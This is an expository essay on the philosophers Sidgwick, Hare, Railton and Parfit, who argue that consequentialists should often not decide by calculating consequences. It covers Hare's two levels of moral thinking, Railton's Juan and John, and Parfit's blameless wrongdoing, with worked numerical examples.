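# Consequentialist arguments against always calculating consequences: Sidgwick, Hare, Railton and Parfit

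## The difference between what makes an act right and how to decide

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends on how good its outcome is. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, ranks outcomes by the total well-being they contain and gives everyone's well-being equal weight. Sidgwick, Hare, Railton and Parfit each either held consequentialism or defended it against critics. They argued that people should often not choose between acts by estimating what each would lead to and doing the better one, though this seems the obvious way for a consequentialist to choose.

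The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave utilitarianism its fullest nineteenth-century treatment in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874 and cited here in its posthumous seventh edition (1907). R. M. Hare, who taught at Oxford, divided moral thinking into two levels in *Moral Thinking* (1981). The American philosopher Peter Railton asked in "Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality" (1984) whether a committed consequentialist could still be a good friend or spouse. Derek Parfit, also at Oxford, began *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by examining theories whose aims people achieve less well when they try to achieve them. Hare and Parfit both acknowledged Sidgwick's book as a source, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004).

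Consequentialism has two main versions. Act consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no available act would have a better outcome. Rule consequentialism is the view that an act is right if it accords with the rules whose general acceptance would have the best outcome. Richard Brandt, an American philosopher who favoured a rule version, showed how the two can disagree about a single act by imagining a boy who mows a lawn for an agreed sum and then asks for his money. On the act version, the householder should pay only if there is no better use for the cash, whereas on the rule version he should simply pay, because people gain so much from being able to make agreements that hold. The problem of calculation arises mainly for the act version, which is the version discussed from here on.

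### The standard and the method

Sidgwick defined utilitarianism as the theory that the objectively right conduct, in any circumstances, is whatever will produce the most happiness on the whole, counting everyone it affects. He added that this does not make benevolence towards all the only right motive, or always the best one. He wrote that the end by which we judge whether conduct is right need not "always be the end at which we consciously aim". If experience shows that people produce more happiness when they often act from other motives, a utilitarian has reason to prefer those motives.

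The motives Sidgwick had in mind included self-interest and family affection. He argued that people generally know their own needs better than a stranger's, and most work hardest for themselves, so a society in which everyone attended equally to everyone would produce less of what makes people happy. He also thought most people can feel strongly only about a few others. If they suppressed those attachments, they would be left with what Aristotle called a watery kindness towards humanity at large, too feeble to hold selfishness in check. Sidgwick added that kind services tend to do more good when they come without effort and from something other than a sense of duty.

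A standard of right action is what makes an act right or wrong, whether or not the agent thinks about it. A decision method is the way a person decides what to do, such as calculating, following a rule or acting from affection. Railton's terms "objective" and "subjective" consequentialism mark the same division. The American philosopher R. Eugene Bales (1971) stated the distinction in *Act-utilitarianism*, which later writers still cite for it. He distinguished an account of "right-making characteristics" from a "decision-making procedure", and argued that a family of objections to act utilitarianism depends on confusing the two.

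The argument also appeared in Polish, in Bales's *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973), which goes through the objections in turn. The simplest is that calculation takes time, so someone who stops to compare the benefits of rescuing and not rescuing a drowning man lets him drown. A more ambitious objection is that calculation leads to an infinite regress. Suppose an agent can do A or B. Weighing A against B is itself an act, C, with its own drawbacks, so a consistent calculator must first ask whether to do C. Asking that is another act, D, which must be assessed in the same way, and so on without end. Utilitarians such as J. J. C. Smart replied that one can usually follow rules of thumb. Their critics answered that the agent must still decide each time whether to use the rule, which starts the regress again.

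Bales thought both parties wrongly assumed that anyone who accepts the act-utilitarian standard must also decide by estimating and comparing the probable consequences of every option. The standard doesn't require this procedure. The objections may well prove that the procedure is unworkable or self-defeating, but the standard could still be true. Bales compared the case with physics. A man in a burning building who began computing whether a jump from the first floor would kill him would die in the flames, but nobody infers that Newton's laws are useless for managing the world. Bales held that a true account of rightness would likewise be useful, because it would give people something to look for and a way to test which rules of thumb are working.

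Bales acknowledged two limits to the distinction. First, Smart had written that act utilitarianism was meant to be a method for deciding, so Bales was correcting some of the theory's defenders as well as its critics. Second, some objections concern the standard itself. Brandt described a Frenchman in wartime England, where the government has asked people to heat their rooms to no more than 50°F. The Frenchman reasons that nearly all the English will comply, that a few warm rooms will not affect the war, and that he may therefore turn his heating up to 70°F. Bales conceded that if this is right by the act-utilitarian standard, Brandt has found a serious flaw in the standard. Separating the standard from the method answers the complaint that nobody could live by the theory, but not the objection that its verdicts are wrong.

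All four philosophers rejected naive consequentialism, which means using the consequentialist standard as the decision method in every case and trusting one's own estimate of the outcomes. Philosophers use "naive" in this sense, as do members of the effective altruism movement, who try to work out how to do the most good. Richard Yetter Chappell (2022), in *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism*, contrasts the naive utilitarian, who acts on crude sums of the most obvious effects, with a prudent one, who corrects for the known unreliability of such sums. A topic page on the movement's online forum, *Naive vs sophisticated consequentialism*, makes the distinction slightly differently, by whether a person considers indirect and less visible consequences.

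### Sidgwick on the rules people already keep

If consequentialists should not calculate every time, they need something else to guide most decisions. Sidgwick proposed common-sense morality, the rules that most people accept, such as keeping promises, telling the truth and caring for one's family. He spent the longest chapter of his book on utilitarianism arguing that these rules already mostly serve the general happiness.

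Sidgwick concluded that ordinary morality is "at least unconsciously Utilitarian", partly because its rules are useful and partly because their accepted exceptions fall where the rules stop being useful. For a utilitarian, keeping promises matters because people need to be able to rely on the expectations that promises create. Most people also think that a promise binds less when circumstances have materially changed, so that the original expectation no longer fits the facts, or when keeping it would injure the person to whom it was made, and so would not benefit them. They think that a promise obtained by fraud need not bind at all, and guaranteeing that such promises were kept would encourage fraud. Sidgwick found a similar pattern in truth-telling, where people hesitate to insist on the rule when the truth would be bad news for an invalid.

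The fit is only rough, though, because the people who handed these rules down had narrow sympathies and a poor grasp of cause and effect, and because rules can outlast the conditions that made them useful. Sidgwick therefore refused to accept the existing code wholesale as the best available guide to happiness. He also thought that no utilitarian could replace it with a new one. A code designed for people without their existing moral habits would not suit any known people, and those habits are as hard to change as much else in human nature. The reformer has to start from existing morality and ask what a particular change would do in the society that has it. In the meantime, Sidgwick wrote, a utilitarian will generally conform to the code and encourage others to do so.

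Before departing from a rule, a utilitarian has to consider several harms beyond the immediate result. Other people's disapproval is painful, and it also reduces the utilitarian's power to do good later. The new rule may be too subtle for the people who would have to use it. Setting an example is more effective at weakening an old rule than at establishing a new one, so the utilitarian may do only the first, and may also weaken respect for other moral rules. Breaking the rule can also weaken the utilitarian's own settled habits, which help people resist temptation and depend heavily on the agreement of others.

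Sidgwick went on to separate two sorts of exception. Suppose a man lies when someone asks how he voted in a secret ballot. His reasons hold for every voter in his position, and if they are good ones he has in effect found a more detailed rule that everyone could follow. Other exceptions work only because they are rare. One traveller can cross a bridge that would collapse under an army. Likewise a person might think a lie harmless precisely because most people will go on telling the truth. Sidgwick did not dismiss this reasoning as always unsound, but he thought that a conscientious person could very seldom be sure enough of the facts to act on it. (It also led him to some notorious remarks about secrecy.)

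Sidgwick still thought calculation was necessary. He saw estimating pleasures and pains, however roughly, as the only way to settle whether a rule needs changing, and he thought sensible people already do something like it when they choose a profession or a school for their children. He also held that it is always wrong to knowingly do what one believes to be less than best for the general happiness. So his utilitarian keeps a promise because he judges that keeping it is best, after counting all the harms of breaking it. This calculation is much better than the naive one, but it leaves open how far people should trust themselves to make it on the spot. Hare addresses that question with his two levels of moral thinking.

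### How calculation goes wrong

Ben Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, collects the usual reasons for expecting a society of people who always calculate consequences to be less happy than one that accepts ordinary morality. Calculation takes time, and some choices must be made quickly. People cannot foresee most of the effects of what they do. Sidgwick had already noted how badly they forecast even their own pleasures, and the task is larger when they must forecast everyone else's too.

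People who calculate consequences are also unlikely to err at random, because a complicated estimate gives them many places to tilt the result in their own favour, sometimes without noticing. Eggleston gives the example of a taxpayer who wonders who will really suffer if he fudges his return to buy a huge television, and reasons that the purchase will improve his life and stimulate the economy. People think hardest about breaking a rule when they stand to gain by it, which is also when their judgement is worst, so more thought may make them more confident without making them more accurate.

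Loss of trust would be a problem even if the calculator made no mistakes. People make agreements with someone because they expect him to treat honesty or a promise as a reason in itself. If they know that he will reconsider every commitment when the time comes to keep it, some of them will not deal with him, and he will lose the benefits of cooperation before he has made any promise. Sidgwick made the related point that a broken promise reduces the confidence of everyone who hears of it, including the person it lets down.

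### A worked example

An invented case shows how much these errors can matter. Suppose that on 100 occasions a person has made a promise and, after thinking it over, estimates that breaking it would have the better outcome. The estimate is right on 10 occasions, when breaking the promise would produce 5 more units of well-being than keeping it. It is wrong on the other 90, when breaking the promise would produce 2 fewer units, counting the damage to trust. The person cannot tell at the time which estimates are right.

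| Policy | Result compared with keeping every promise |
|---|---|
| Break the promise every time | (10 × 5) − (90 × 2) = −130 |
| Keep the promise every time | 0 |
| Break it only on the 10 occasions when that is better | 10 × 5 = +50 |

The last policy is the best of the three, but someone who cannot pick out the 10 cannot follow it. That leaves the first two, and keeping has much better results. Let *p* be the share of occasions on which the estimate is right. Breaking does better on average only if 5*p* exceeds 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be greater than 2/7, or about 29%, and in the example it is 10%.

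Keeping every promise is therefore the better policy, yet 10 of the kept promises are wrong by the act-consequentialist standard, because on those occasions another available act would have had a better outcome. These claims are consistent if the standard of rightness is separate from the method of deciding. Calling the 10 acts wrong depends on judging acts by their actual outcomes, as Bales did. A consequentialist who judges by reasonable expectation would say it was right to keep all 100 promises, since each breach has an expected value of −1.3 units.

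The case for keeping promises also rests entirely on facts about error. If the same person's estimates were right 40 times in 100, breaking would gain 200 units and lose 120, so the naive policy would do better. If each mistaken breach lost 20 units instead of 2, the estimate would have to be right more than 80% of the time. The arithmetic can also support exceptions. Suppose 20 of the 100 occasions share some feature the person can recognise in advance, and 8 of the 10 real gains fall among them. Breaking the promise on those 20 gains 40 units and loses 24, which beats keeping every time by 16. This is the sort of exception Sidgwick allowed, a more detailed rule for a recognisable class of cases, provided that the person can identify the class reliably when he would like to be free of the promise.

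## Hare's two levels of moral thinking

Hare agreed with Sidgwick that utilitarians should mostly keep to ordinary moral principles, but he said more about how people should choose those principles and when they should set them aside. At what he called the intuitive level of moral thinking, people apply principles they have already learned. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to select the principles and settle conflicts between them. Hare gave the full account in *Moral Thinking* and an earlier version in a lecture, *Moral Conflicts* (1978).

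### The archangel and the prole

Hare explained the levels through two imaginary extremes. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, and no human weaknesses. When he meets a new situation, he sees at once everything about it, including the consequences of each possible act, and he chooses an act he could accept no matter which of the people involved he was. He has no use for principles or good habits, because he can work out every case from scratch in a moment. The prole, whom Hare named after the lower class in George Orwell's *1984*, cannot think critically even when he has plenty of time. He has to get his principles from other people, by education or imitation.

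Hare thought nobody is wholly an archangel or wholly a prole. He wrote that "we all share the characteristics of both to limited and varying degrees", and that the mixture changes from one time to another. He therefore thought philosophers could not say in general when a person should think critically, because that depends on the person's abilities and character at the time. He joked that people who overrate themselves risk becoming fallen archangels. But people cannot all be proles all the time, because then nobody would have chosen the principles they follow. Hare remarked that we would need a God to do the critical thinking for us and reveal the results through our consciences.

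For Hare, the right act is whatever the archangel would choose. People who cannot reproduce the archangel's reasoning can still do what is most likely to be right, which is roughly what Hare called the rational thing to do. In the example of the 100 promises, keeping them all is rational in this sense, although an archangel would break 10 of them.

### How people come by their principles

Hare thought that everyday principles must be fairly simple. People can learn only so much complexity, and because no two situations are exactly alike, a useful principle has to pick out a few features that many situations share. He compared a person without such principles to a driver who has forgotten how to drive and must decide afresh at each moment how to use the steering wheel and brake.

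To choose between simple principles, a critical thinker asks what would happen if people generally accepted each one, rather than what would happen if everyone followed it correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* illustrates the difference with adultery. A principle that permits adultery when a marriage is breaking up anyway might do more good than a flat prohibition if people applied it accurately. But if there are would-be seducers who can easily persuade themselves that a marriage is as good as over, the flat prohibition may be better to teach.

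The critical thinker must also weigh each effect, good or bad, by its likelihood. Hare gave the hypothetical example of seat belts that reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%. The thought of a driver who lies unconscious in a burning car, but would have been thrown clear without a belt, is not a good reason to leave the belt off. (If the average harm in the 5% were more than 19 times the average benefit in the 95%, it would be better not to wear one.) Hare thought that novelists such as D. H. Lawrence had damaged popular morality by encouraging the same mistake, because they described marriages in which fidelity led to misery so vividly that readers thought such marriages were common.

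Parents and teachers then have to make the chosen principles firm. Hare refused to call them rules of thumb, because a navigator who departs from a rule of thumb feels no guilt. He imagined smuggling a young woman through the Berlin Wall in a trunk to save her from the East German police. When a guard asks what is in the trunk, Hare is quite sure he ought to lie, and he feels guilty when he does. He thought he would be a morally worse man without that feeling. A strong aversion to lying also protects people from self-serving reasoning like that of Eggleston's taxpayer.

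People return to critical thinking when their principles conflict. Hare's example was a father who has promised his children a picnic on the river at Oxford when an old friend arrives from Australia, for one afternoon only, and wants to see the colleges. The father cannot settle the matter by consulting the feelings his upbringing gave him, because those feelings conflict. People also need critical thinking for cases so unusual that their principles may not fit, and for deciding which principles to adopt or teach. People remain somewhat attached to a principle even when they override it, so if the father decides to show his friend the colleges, he will still feel a twinge about the picnic.

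Hare believed that critical thinking has to be utilitarian because of what "ought" means. In his view, to say that someone ought to do something is to prescribe it for every exactly similar situation, whatever one's own place in it. A driver who wants to move a stranger's bicycle so that she can park must therefore give the cyclist's preference the same weight as her own. If she does this for everyone affected, she can prescribe only the act that best satisfies their preferences in total, which is what preference utilitarianism requires. Thomas Nagel, who reviewed *Moral Thinking* for the London Review of Books in 1982, objected that a libertarian and a socialist can each prescribe a view about taxation for everyone, whoever turns out to be rich or poor. He concluded that Hare had smuggled a moral intuition into his account of the language. Munzer (1984), in *Intuition and Security in Moral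 Philosophy*, doubted that even philosophers could reliably tell their intuitions about language from their moral ones. But people can accept the two levels without this argument if they have other grounds for utilitarianism, or for some other theory that tells them how to choose principles.

### Killing one patient to save two

Critics of utilitarianism often describe cases in which it seems to require something terrible. *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, by the philosopher of education Kevin McDonough (1992), recounts one that Hare discussed, in which someone could save two other people by killing a "down-and-out" against his will and using his heart and kidneys. If only the number of deaths matters, the killing has the better outcome.

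Hare replied that critical thinking would give people a firm principle against murder, and that nobody in a real hospital would have good enough reason to override it. The killer would need to be almost certain that the man had no connections and that everyone involved would keep the secret. Suppose, for illustration, that success means a net gain of one life, while discovery means a net loss of nine because frightened people stay away from hospitals. The killing would then save lives on average only if the chance of keeping it secret were above 90%. Hare doubted that anyone could have such confidence in many actual situations, "if any at all".

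The American philosopher Gary Varner defended Hare at length in *Personhood, Ethics, and Animal Cognition* (2012). In a review of the same title, Berkey (2012) explains that Varner admits a doctor should kill one patient to save five if we stipulate all the relevant consequences. Hare claims that our revulsion at this verdict is no evidence against it, because we learned the revulsion as part of a principle fitted to the real world, where nobody can guarantee such consequences. It naturally persists when a philosopher invents a case in which they are guaranteed. Hare said much the same about Bernard Williams's example of a man who can save nineteen innocent people by shooting a twentieth. Decent people would shoot only with the greatest repugnance, and a utilitarian can agree that they should feel it.

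Nagel accepted this defence against bizarre examples. He thought it much better for people to feel overwhelming revulsion at torture than to consider it case by case. But he doubted that usefulness fully explains such feelings. Someone who refuses to betray a friend seems to respond to the friend and the trust between them. On Hare's account that impression is a kind of illusion, because the ultimate justification is that people do more good if they are firmly disposed not to betray each other.

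The organ case raises the same doubt. People are horrified by what happens to the man, even after they accept that nobody will find out. Hare can say that a useful disposition would feel exactly like this, but people would also feel this way if killing the man were wrong in itself, so the horror doesn't favour either theory. Berkey notes that opponents can reverse Hare's explanation and say that happiness has only secondary importance and utilitarians have mistaken it for the foundation of morality. Hare has also shown only that a utilitarian would want people to have the intuition, not that they have it because it is useful.

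Hare's reply weakens an objection to utilitarianism without giving a reason to believe the theory. He thought the logic of "ought" supplied that reason. Anyone who rejects that argument, as Nagel did, needs some other strong case for utilitarianism before dismissing the intuition as a by-product of good training. The reply also does not cover cases that could really occur. Berkey supposes that total happiness in the actual world would rise if common morality required everyone to have at least two children. If so, a defender of Hare could not say that our objections to the rule come from applying a sound principle to an unreal case.

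Hare wrote that he might have much more demanding principles if he were as saintly as Albert Schweitzer or Mother Teresa. A utilitarian has reason to ask less of ordinary people, since a demand that nearly everyone rejects does little good. Nagel also objected, however, that Hare was rejecting principles because of his own partiality, even though they would do more good if he accepted them. Hare can reply that his principles are the best he can live by, but he then has to admit that they sometimes permit acts an archangel would condemn.

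### Whether one mind can hold both views

Williams argued that people cannot see their principles in both of the ways that Hare's theory requires. A principle against lying works only if it makes the lie itself look wrong to the person who holds it. From the critical point of view, all that matters is satisfying preferences, and the person's aversion to lying is a means to that. Williams wrote in 1988 that responses like this aversion "constitute a way of seeing the situation", which he argued nobody can combine with seeing it as the archangel does.

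Hare had anticipated the objection in *Moral Thinking*. He wrote that a commander in battle can think at the same time about tactical details, the overall aim of victory and the principles of war he learned in training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the comparison weak, because a commander follows such principles only while they serve his aim. This makes them rules of thumb, and Hare had insisted that moral principles are stronger than that.

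The lie at the Berlin Wall is a better case for Hare. The smuggler feels guilty about a lie while judging it to be right, so a principle can evidently keep some force in a person who has decided to break it. According to Delon (2020), in *Valuing humane lives in two-level utilitarianism*, Williams objected that the two sets of thoughts are unstable once a person reflects on them together. Williams did not claim that recovering from the utilitarian point of view was impossibly difficult.

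Later defenders of Hare have suggested that people take the two views at different times. Dale Miller argued in 2014 that we can look at our moral feelings with detachment for a while, but that the ordinary feelings soon return. Varner cited psychological research that distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Delon doubts that this research helps, since it often emphasises how unreliable fast thinking is and leaves open how a person knows when to switch back. *The Coherence of Two-Level Utilitarianism* (*Utilitas*, 1994) considers the idea that a person is never vividly conscious of both thoughts at once, and calls it "a sort of mystification" even if it can be made to work.

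If people step back from a principle and remember only that it exists to produce good results, they will be tempted to ask whether it is producing them now. If they also remember that they adopted it because their estimates are biased, they have a reason to distrust their answer. Remembering this answers part of Williams's worry, because it helps people keep to the principle when their judgement is likely to be worst. But it doesn't make the lie look wrong in itself, and it does little to help someone who is confident that his judgement is good.

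### How often principles conflict

McDonough thought the division between levels would break down in ordinary life. Hare used an everyday problem, the picnic at Oxford, to show why intuitive thinking is not enough. If a father must reason like an archangel to decide how to spend an afternoon, he will have to do so constantly. He will also keep reaching verdicts that clash with his upbringing, and each time he will have to treat a deeply held principle as a useful fiction. McDonough called training people for this a "schizophrenic" moral education.

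Hare had already allowed in *Moral Thinking* that people sometimes just feel sure which of two principles matters more, and can act on that without critical thinking. The Oxford philosopher J. O. Urmson found it absurd to describe the father as caught between rules, because he is weighing many considerations, none of them decisive. Hare answered in his 1988 replies to critics that his principles include loose ones, such as being nice to one's friends, and that people can learn from experience how to apply them, as jurors learn to tell whether a witness is truthful. McDonough replied that loose principles leave most of the deciding to judgement. He had heard of a judge who dismissed a child's testimony because the child had exaggerated a number. Distrusting exaggeration is a good rule, but the judge needed to see that it didn't apply in this case.

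McDonough also used two of Hare's remarks that seem to conflict. Hare told the economist John Harsanyi that people facing real risk and uncertainty should normally decide at the intuitive level. But he told the philosopher William Frankena that nearly every act helps form the habits of the person who does it, so we should end up applying act-utilitarian thinking "to pretty well all our acts to some degree". The remarks are consistent if most of this thinking is light supervision. A man who notices that he has been short with a fool, and resolves to be more patient, is thinking about results and habits without adding up everyone's preferences.

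McDonough compared Hare's moral agents to tennis players, who react by trained instinct during a match and study their shots on video afterwards. People can likewise think through a clash between promises and hospitality at leisure and be readier for the next one. They cannot prepare for every clash, because, as Hare insisted, a principle that listed all its exceptions would be too long to learn. For the rest they need judgement, and McDonough, following Aristotle, thought that people with good judgement weigh friendship, family and the general welfare against one another without making any of them supreme. Hare could agree that sensible people decide largely in this way but deny that this explains what makes their decisions right. McDonough's objection is therefore stronger against Hare's account of everyday thinking, which relies heavily on learned principles, than against his utilitarian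 standard.

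## Good character that leads to wrong acts: Railton and Parfit

Hare's utilitarian relies on learned principles for most decisions. People also do a great deal for each other out of love, and Railton, in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, asked whether a consequentialist could act out of love too. His first example is John, whom many people consider a model husband. When a friend praises how well he cares for his wife, Anne, John replies that people should help each other when they are in a specially good position to do so, and that he knows better than anyone what Anne needs. He is also so fond of her, he says, that caring for her is no great burden, and life would be awful if people didn't take special care of those they love.

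John means what he says, and none of it is selfish. But Railton thought hearing it might hurt Anne, because she might have hoped that John looked after her partly for her own sake. John treats his marriage, and even his affection, as facts that bear on where he can do the most good. Railton called this alienation, meaning roughly a separation from something that results in a loss, whether or not anyone notices it. He thought people who aren't consequentialists could have the same problem. His character Helen supports her friend Lisa through a long depression, then tells her that she deserved the support after all she had done for Helen. Lisa may find this talk of what friends owe each other just as chilling.

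Railton contrasted John with Juan, who says that he loves his wife, Linda, and that after all they have been through it is almost a part of him to do things for her. When his friend asks about the needier people he could be helping, Juan answers that the world is better for having marriages like his, and that nobody could have one if everyone kept asking who was neediest. He adds that people who try to save the world by themselves burn out, though he admits that he can't always put family first. Juan has thought about the general good as seriously as John has, but he helps Linda for her own sake.

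Railton explained the difference by distinguishing a decision method from a standard. Subjective consequentialism, the decision method, is the view that people should try to work out, at every choice, which act would most promote the good, and then try to do it. Objective consequentialism, the standard, is only the view that the right act is the one that would in fact most promote the good. A sophisticated consequentialist is committed to leading the life with the best outcomes, but not to any particular decision method. Juan seems to be one because he meets what Railton called a counterfactual condition. He doesn't usually act in order to do what is right, but he would try to lead a different sort of life if he thought his own was morally indefensible.

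### An aim in the background

Railton argued that Juan can love Linda wholeheartedly without hiding this condition from himself. He gave the example of a tennis player whose obsession with winning keeps him from playing his best. A professional tells him to devote himself to the game and think less about his performance. The player does so, plays better, and comes to enjoy tennis for its own sake. He knows he would have given up the experiment if his results had got worse. He still wants to win, but he has learned to recognise constant thoughts of winning as a return of his old bad habit.

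Railton thought that a man can care about a person for her own sake even if he would give her up under some conditions. A critic who denied this would, in his view, be confusing the strength of a commitment with its structure. A man can be devoted to both his wife and his child, although at most one of them can come first when their needs conflict. Caring about someone for her own sake partly means treating her needs as a direct reason to act, and a stronger reason can still outweigh that one.

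### Juan's extra trip

Juan and Linda live apart and normally see each other every other week. One week Linda seems depressed and harried, so Juan decides to make an extra trip. If he stayed at home, he could send the fare to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton supposes that the well would do more good than the trip, even after counting Linda's low spirits, Juan's guilt and any damage to the marriage. Juan knows this and could write the cheque if he tried, but he goes to see Linda.

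By the act-consequentialist standard the trip is wrong, because a better act was available. But Juan would have stayed at home only if he were less devoted to Linda, and Railton suggested that a less devoted Juan might do less good over his whole life, perhaps because he would become more cynical and self-centred. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Juan makes ten such trips, each of which does 5 units less good than a donation would have done. A less devoted Juan would make none of the trips but would do 80 units less good in the rest of his life. The devoted Juan then does 50 units less good through his trips but 30 units more good overall, so his is the better character even though it leads to ten wrong acts. He would do better still if he could keep all his devotion and skip the trips, but Railton assumes that no such character is available to him.

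If each donation did 10 units more good than the trip, the ten trips would do 100 units less good than the donations, and Juan ought to become less devoted. Railton claimed only that devotion may do more good. A well can supply a village for years, so the argument for devotion is weakest for people rich enough to pay for many wells.

Railton had already made a simpler version of this argument, using the habit of helping at once in emergencies. That habit will occasionally lead to a blunder, much as keeping all 100 promises leads to 10 wrong acts. Juan's case goes further because he knows at the time that he is choosing the worse act. Railton added that calling the trip wrong means only that it was not the best act available. If the trip still seems right, that may be because we dislike the sort of man who would send a cheque to Oxfam while his wife was in distress.

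Railton used this argument to correct Sidgwick's claim that it is always wrong for a man knowingly to do less than he believes best. Railton thought this claim was confused in two ways. First, the man's belief may be false, so the act he thinks worse may be the right one. Second, even if his belief is true, the best character for him may include a willingness to act against the general happiness for the sake of a deep personal commitment. On the second point, Railton accepted Sidgwick's verdict on the act itself, and agreed that Juan's trip was wrong. But Sidgwick was describing the character that utilitarians should admire, and Railton showed that a person with the best available character might sometimes knowingly do wrong.

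### Whether the friendship is still alienated

Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argued that Railton was wrong to locate the problem in Juan's motives. Railton removed the consequentialist standard from those motives but let it govern whether the relationship should continue. Cocking and Oakley held that the conditions for continuing a relationship help to determine what kind of relationship it is. A man who sincerely enjoys a colleague's company, but would drop him on changing jobs, is less than a friend to him. On this view, Juan's love is alienated however warmly he feels, because he is disposed to give it up if it stops serving the general good.

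Railton had already pointed out that most relationships have conditions, and that people often love each other partly for their moral character. Linda might think less of Juan if he didn't care whether his life was defensible. This helps, although people more often leave a friend because of something the friend has done than because strangers need help.

Juan's extra trip to see Linda supports a better reply. Friendship requires some security, so a consequentialist who values it has reason not to be the sort of person who leaves whenever he could do more good elsewhere. Juan goes to Linda even when he knows that the well would do more good. He would try to change his devotion only if he came to think that it did more harm than good over his whole life, so Linda has no reason to fear every appeal from Oxfam. Conee (2001) went further in *Friendship and consequentialism*, arguing that consequentialism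 encourages reasonable people who accept it to be "tremendously good friends".

It remains unclear how often Juan should ask whether his devotion is still for the best. *When Will Your Consequentialist Friend Abandon You for the Greater Good?* examines when such a person should go back to calculating directly. Reviewing his marriage every morning would make Juan much like John, but something must be able to prompt a review if he is to meet Railton's condition. By the consequentialist standard, he should review it whenever doing so would have the best outcome, but this gives him little practical help.

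Usefulness may also be the wrong reason to approve of love. *The Alienation Objection*, an introductory article on utilitarianism, gives the example of visiting a friend in hospital. Concern for the friend seems a fitting reason to go, not just a motive that happens to have good effects. The article describes Chappell's answer that overall well-being matters only because each person matters. A utilitarian who wants to cheer up his friend is therefore already acting on a reason his theory recognises. This explains why Juan may care about Linda for her own sake, but not why he may care about her more than about the villagers. Maguire and Baker argue in *The Alienation Objection to Consequentialism* (2020) that consequentialism cannot by itself account for the authority of every plausible ideal such as friendship, integrity or community.

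### A world of pure do-gooders

Railton asked what would happen to one marriage if the husband always thought about the general good, and Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked what would happen if everyone did. Parfit used the term "pure do-gooders" for people disposed always to try to make the outcome as good as possible. Like Sidgwick, he thought people would be less happy if they gave up their particular attachments. Pure do-gooders would seldom act on love for particular people, or on other strong desires such as the desire to work well, because they would spend most of their time trying to improve the world as a whole.

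Parfit thought that a world full of such people might be worse than one in which people had other motives, even if the do-gooders always picked the best act open to them. The harm would come from the disposition itself, because they would lack the loves that make life go well even if they never made the kind of mistaken estimates that caused harm in the earlier example of the 100 promises. Self-serving mistakes would add to the harm, so Parfit, like Hare, wanted people to be strongly disposed not to kill.

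Parfit called a theory indirectly collectively self-defeating if, when several people try to achieve the aims it gives them, they achieve those aims less well. He thought consequentialism was probably self-defeating in this way, though he assumed the factual claim without trying to prove it. But he denied that the theory therefore fails in its own terms. Consequentialism applies to motives as well as acts. If the world would be worse when everyone is a pure do-gooder, the theory implies that it would be wrong for everyone to become or remain one, so the bad effects would come from a disposition that people should avoid according to the theory.

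Parfit described an important exception. He was writing in January 1983, when hardly anyone was a pure do-gooder and a rich person could fairly easily prevent a lot of suffering. In such a world, he wrote, consequentialism may tell a few people to avoid close personal ties and weaken their other strong desires so that they can do more good. He admitted that this might be a bad life for them, and that they could reasonably ask why the burden should fall on them. Even if the world would be worse without any marriages, Juan therefore still has to show that his own devotion is for the best, given how other people actually live.

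### Clare and blameless wrongdoing

Parfit's version of Juan is a mother called Clare, who can give either some benefit to her child or much greater benefits to an unfortunate stranger. Because she loves her child, she chooses the child. She believes that she is acting wrongly, because helping the stranger would have had a better outcome even if parental love is good in itself. Parfit argued that she need not think herself a bad person, because her love belongs to one of the best sets of motives she could have and it would be wrong for her to get rid of it. He called such cases blameless wrongdoing.

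Parfit and Railton used the word "subjective" differently. Railton's subjective consequentialism is a way of deciding what to do. Parfit called an act subjectively wrong if it is wrong given what the agent believes, or ought to believe, about its effects. A doctor who does something very likely to kill a patient acts wrongly in this sense even if he happens to save the patient's life. Parfit thought people usually deserve blame for such acts. He also held, much as Sidgwick had, that it is wrong to do what one believes will make the outcome worse. Clare's choice is therefore subjectively wrong, and Parfit needed a special reason not to blame her.

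Parfit made the case harder by supposing that Clare must choose between her child's life and the lives of several strangers. She saves her child, and the strangers die. It might have been better if she had never loved her child, but she had no reason to expect that, and nobody can stop loving a child during a rescue. A love that switched off whenever more lives were at stake might be ideal, but he thought that people are incapable of it.

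Critics could object that Clare cannot avoid doing wrong. If she keeps her love, she will sometimes act wrongly because of it, but destroying it would also be wrong. They might say that a moral theory cannot demand the impossible. Parfit replied that this principle is most plausible when it concerns blame, and that Clare can always avoid doing anything that deserves blame.

Parfit rejected a simpler defence of Clare, which holds that an act cannot be wrong if it comes from a disposition that the agent ought to have and ought not to lose. In a case he called My Moral Corruption, an enemy threatens to kill Parfit's children unless he lets the enemy film him acting obscenely. The enemy will later use the film to make him help with minor crimes, by threatening to wreck his career. Parfit knows that he will give in, but he ought to agree to the film because it is the only way to save the children.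 The enemy's gang will also kill them if he later escapes the temptation by abandoning his career. He therefore ought to become disposed to help with the crimes and ought to stay that way. Yet each time he helps, he does so merely to save his career, and that is wrong. People who reject consequentialism can accept every step of this argument, so they cannot object to consequentialism merely because it tells people to make themselves likely to do wrong.

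This structure also raises a problem for Parfit's account of blame. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, imagines a demon who will torture everyone forever unless you take a pill that makes you want other people to suffer, and then keep that desire. You ought to do both, but if you then hurt someone because you want to see them suffer, you deserve disapproval. So an act is not blameless just because it comes from a motive it would be wrong to lose. Parfit's blackmail victim seems open to some blame for the same reason.

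Chappell suggests that Clare seems better than the malicious agent because she wants something good, her child's well-being, and only gives it too much weight. This makes her less blameworthy, but he doubts that she is entirely blameless. To call her entirely blameless, we may have to hold that parents are right to care more about their own children, and so give up the impartial standard. A consequentialist could answer that blaming Clare would do no good. Chappell replies that whether blaming someone is useful is a separate question from whether she deserves it.

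### Judging acts by rules or traits instead

Consequentialists could avoid calling Juan and Clare wrongdoers by changing their standard of right action. Robert Adams, for example, had considered a view on which people must do whatever the most useful kind of conscience would demand. Railton rejected this change because he thought that even the most useful conscience might sometimes demand an act with worse results than another, and that such an act would still be wrong.

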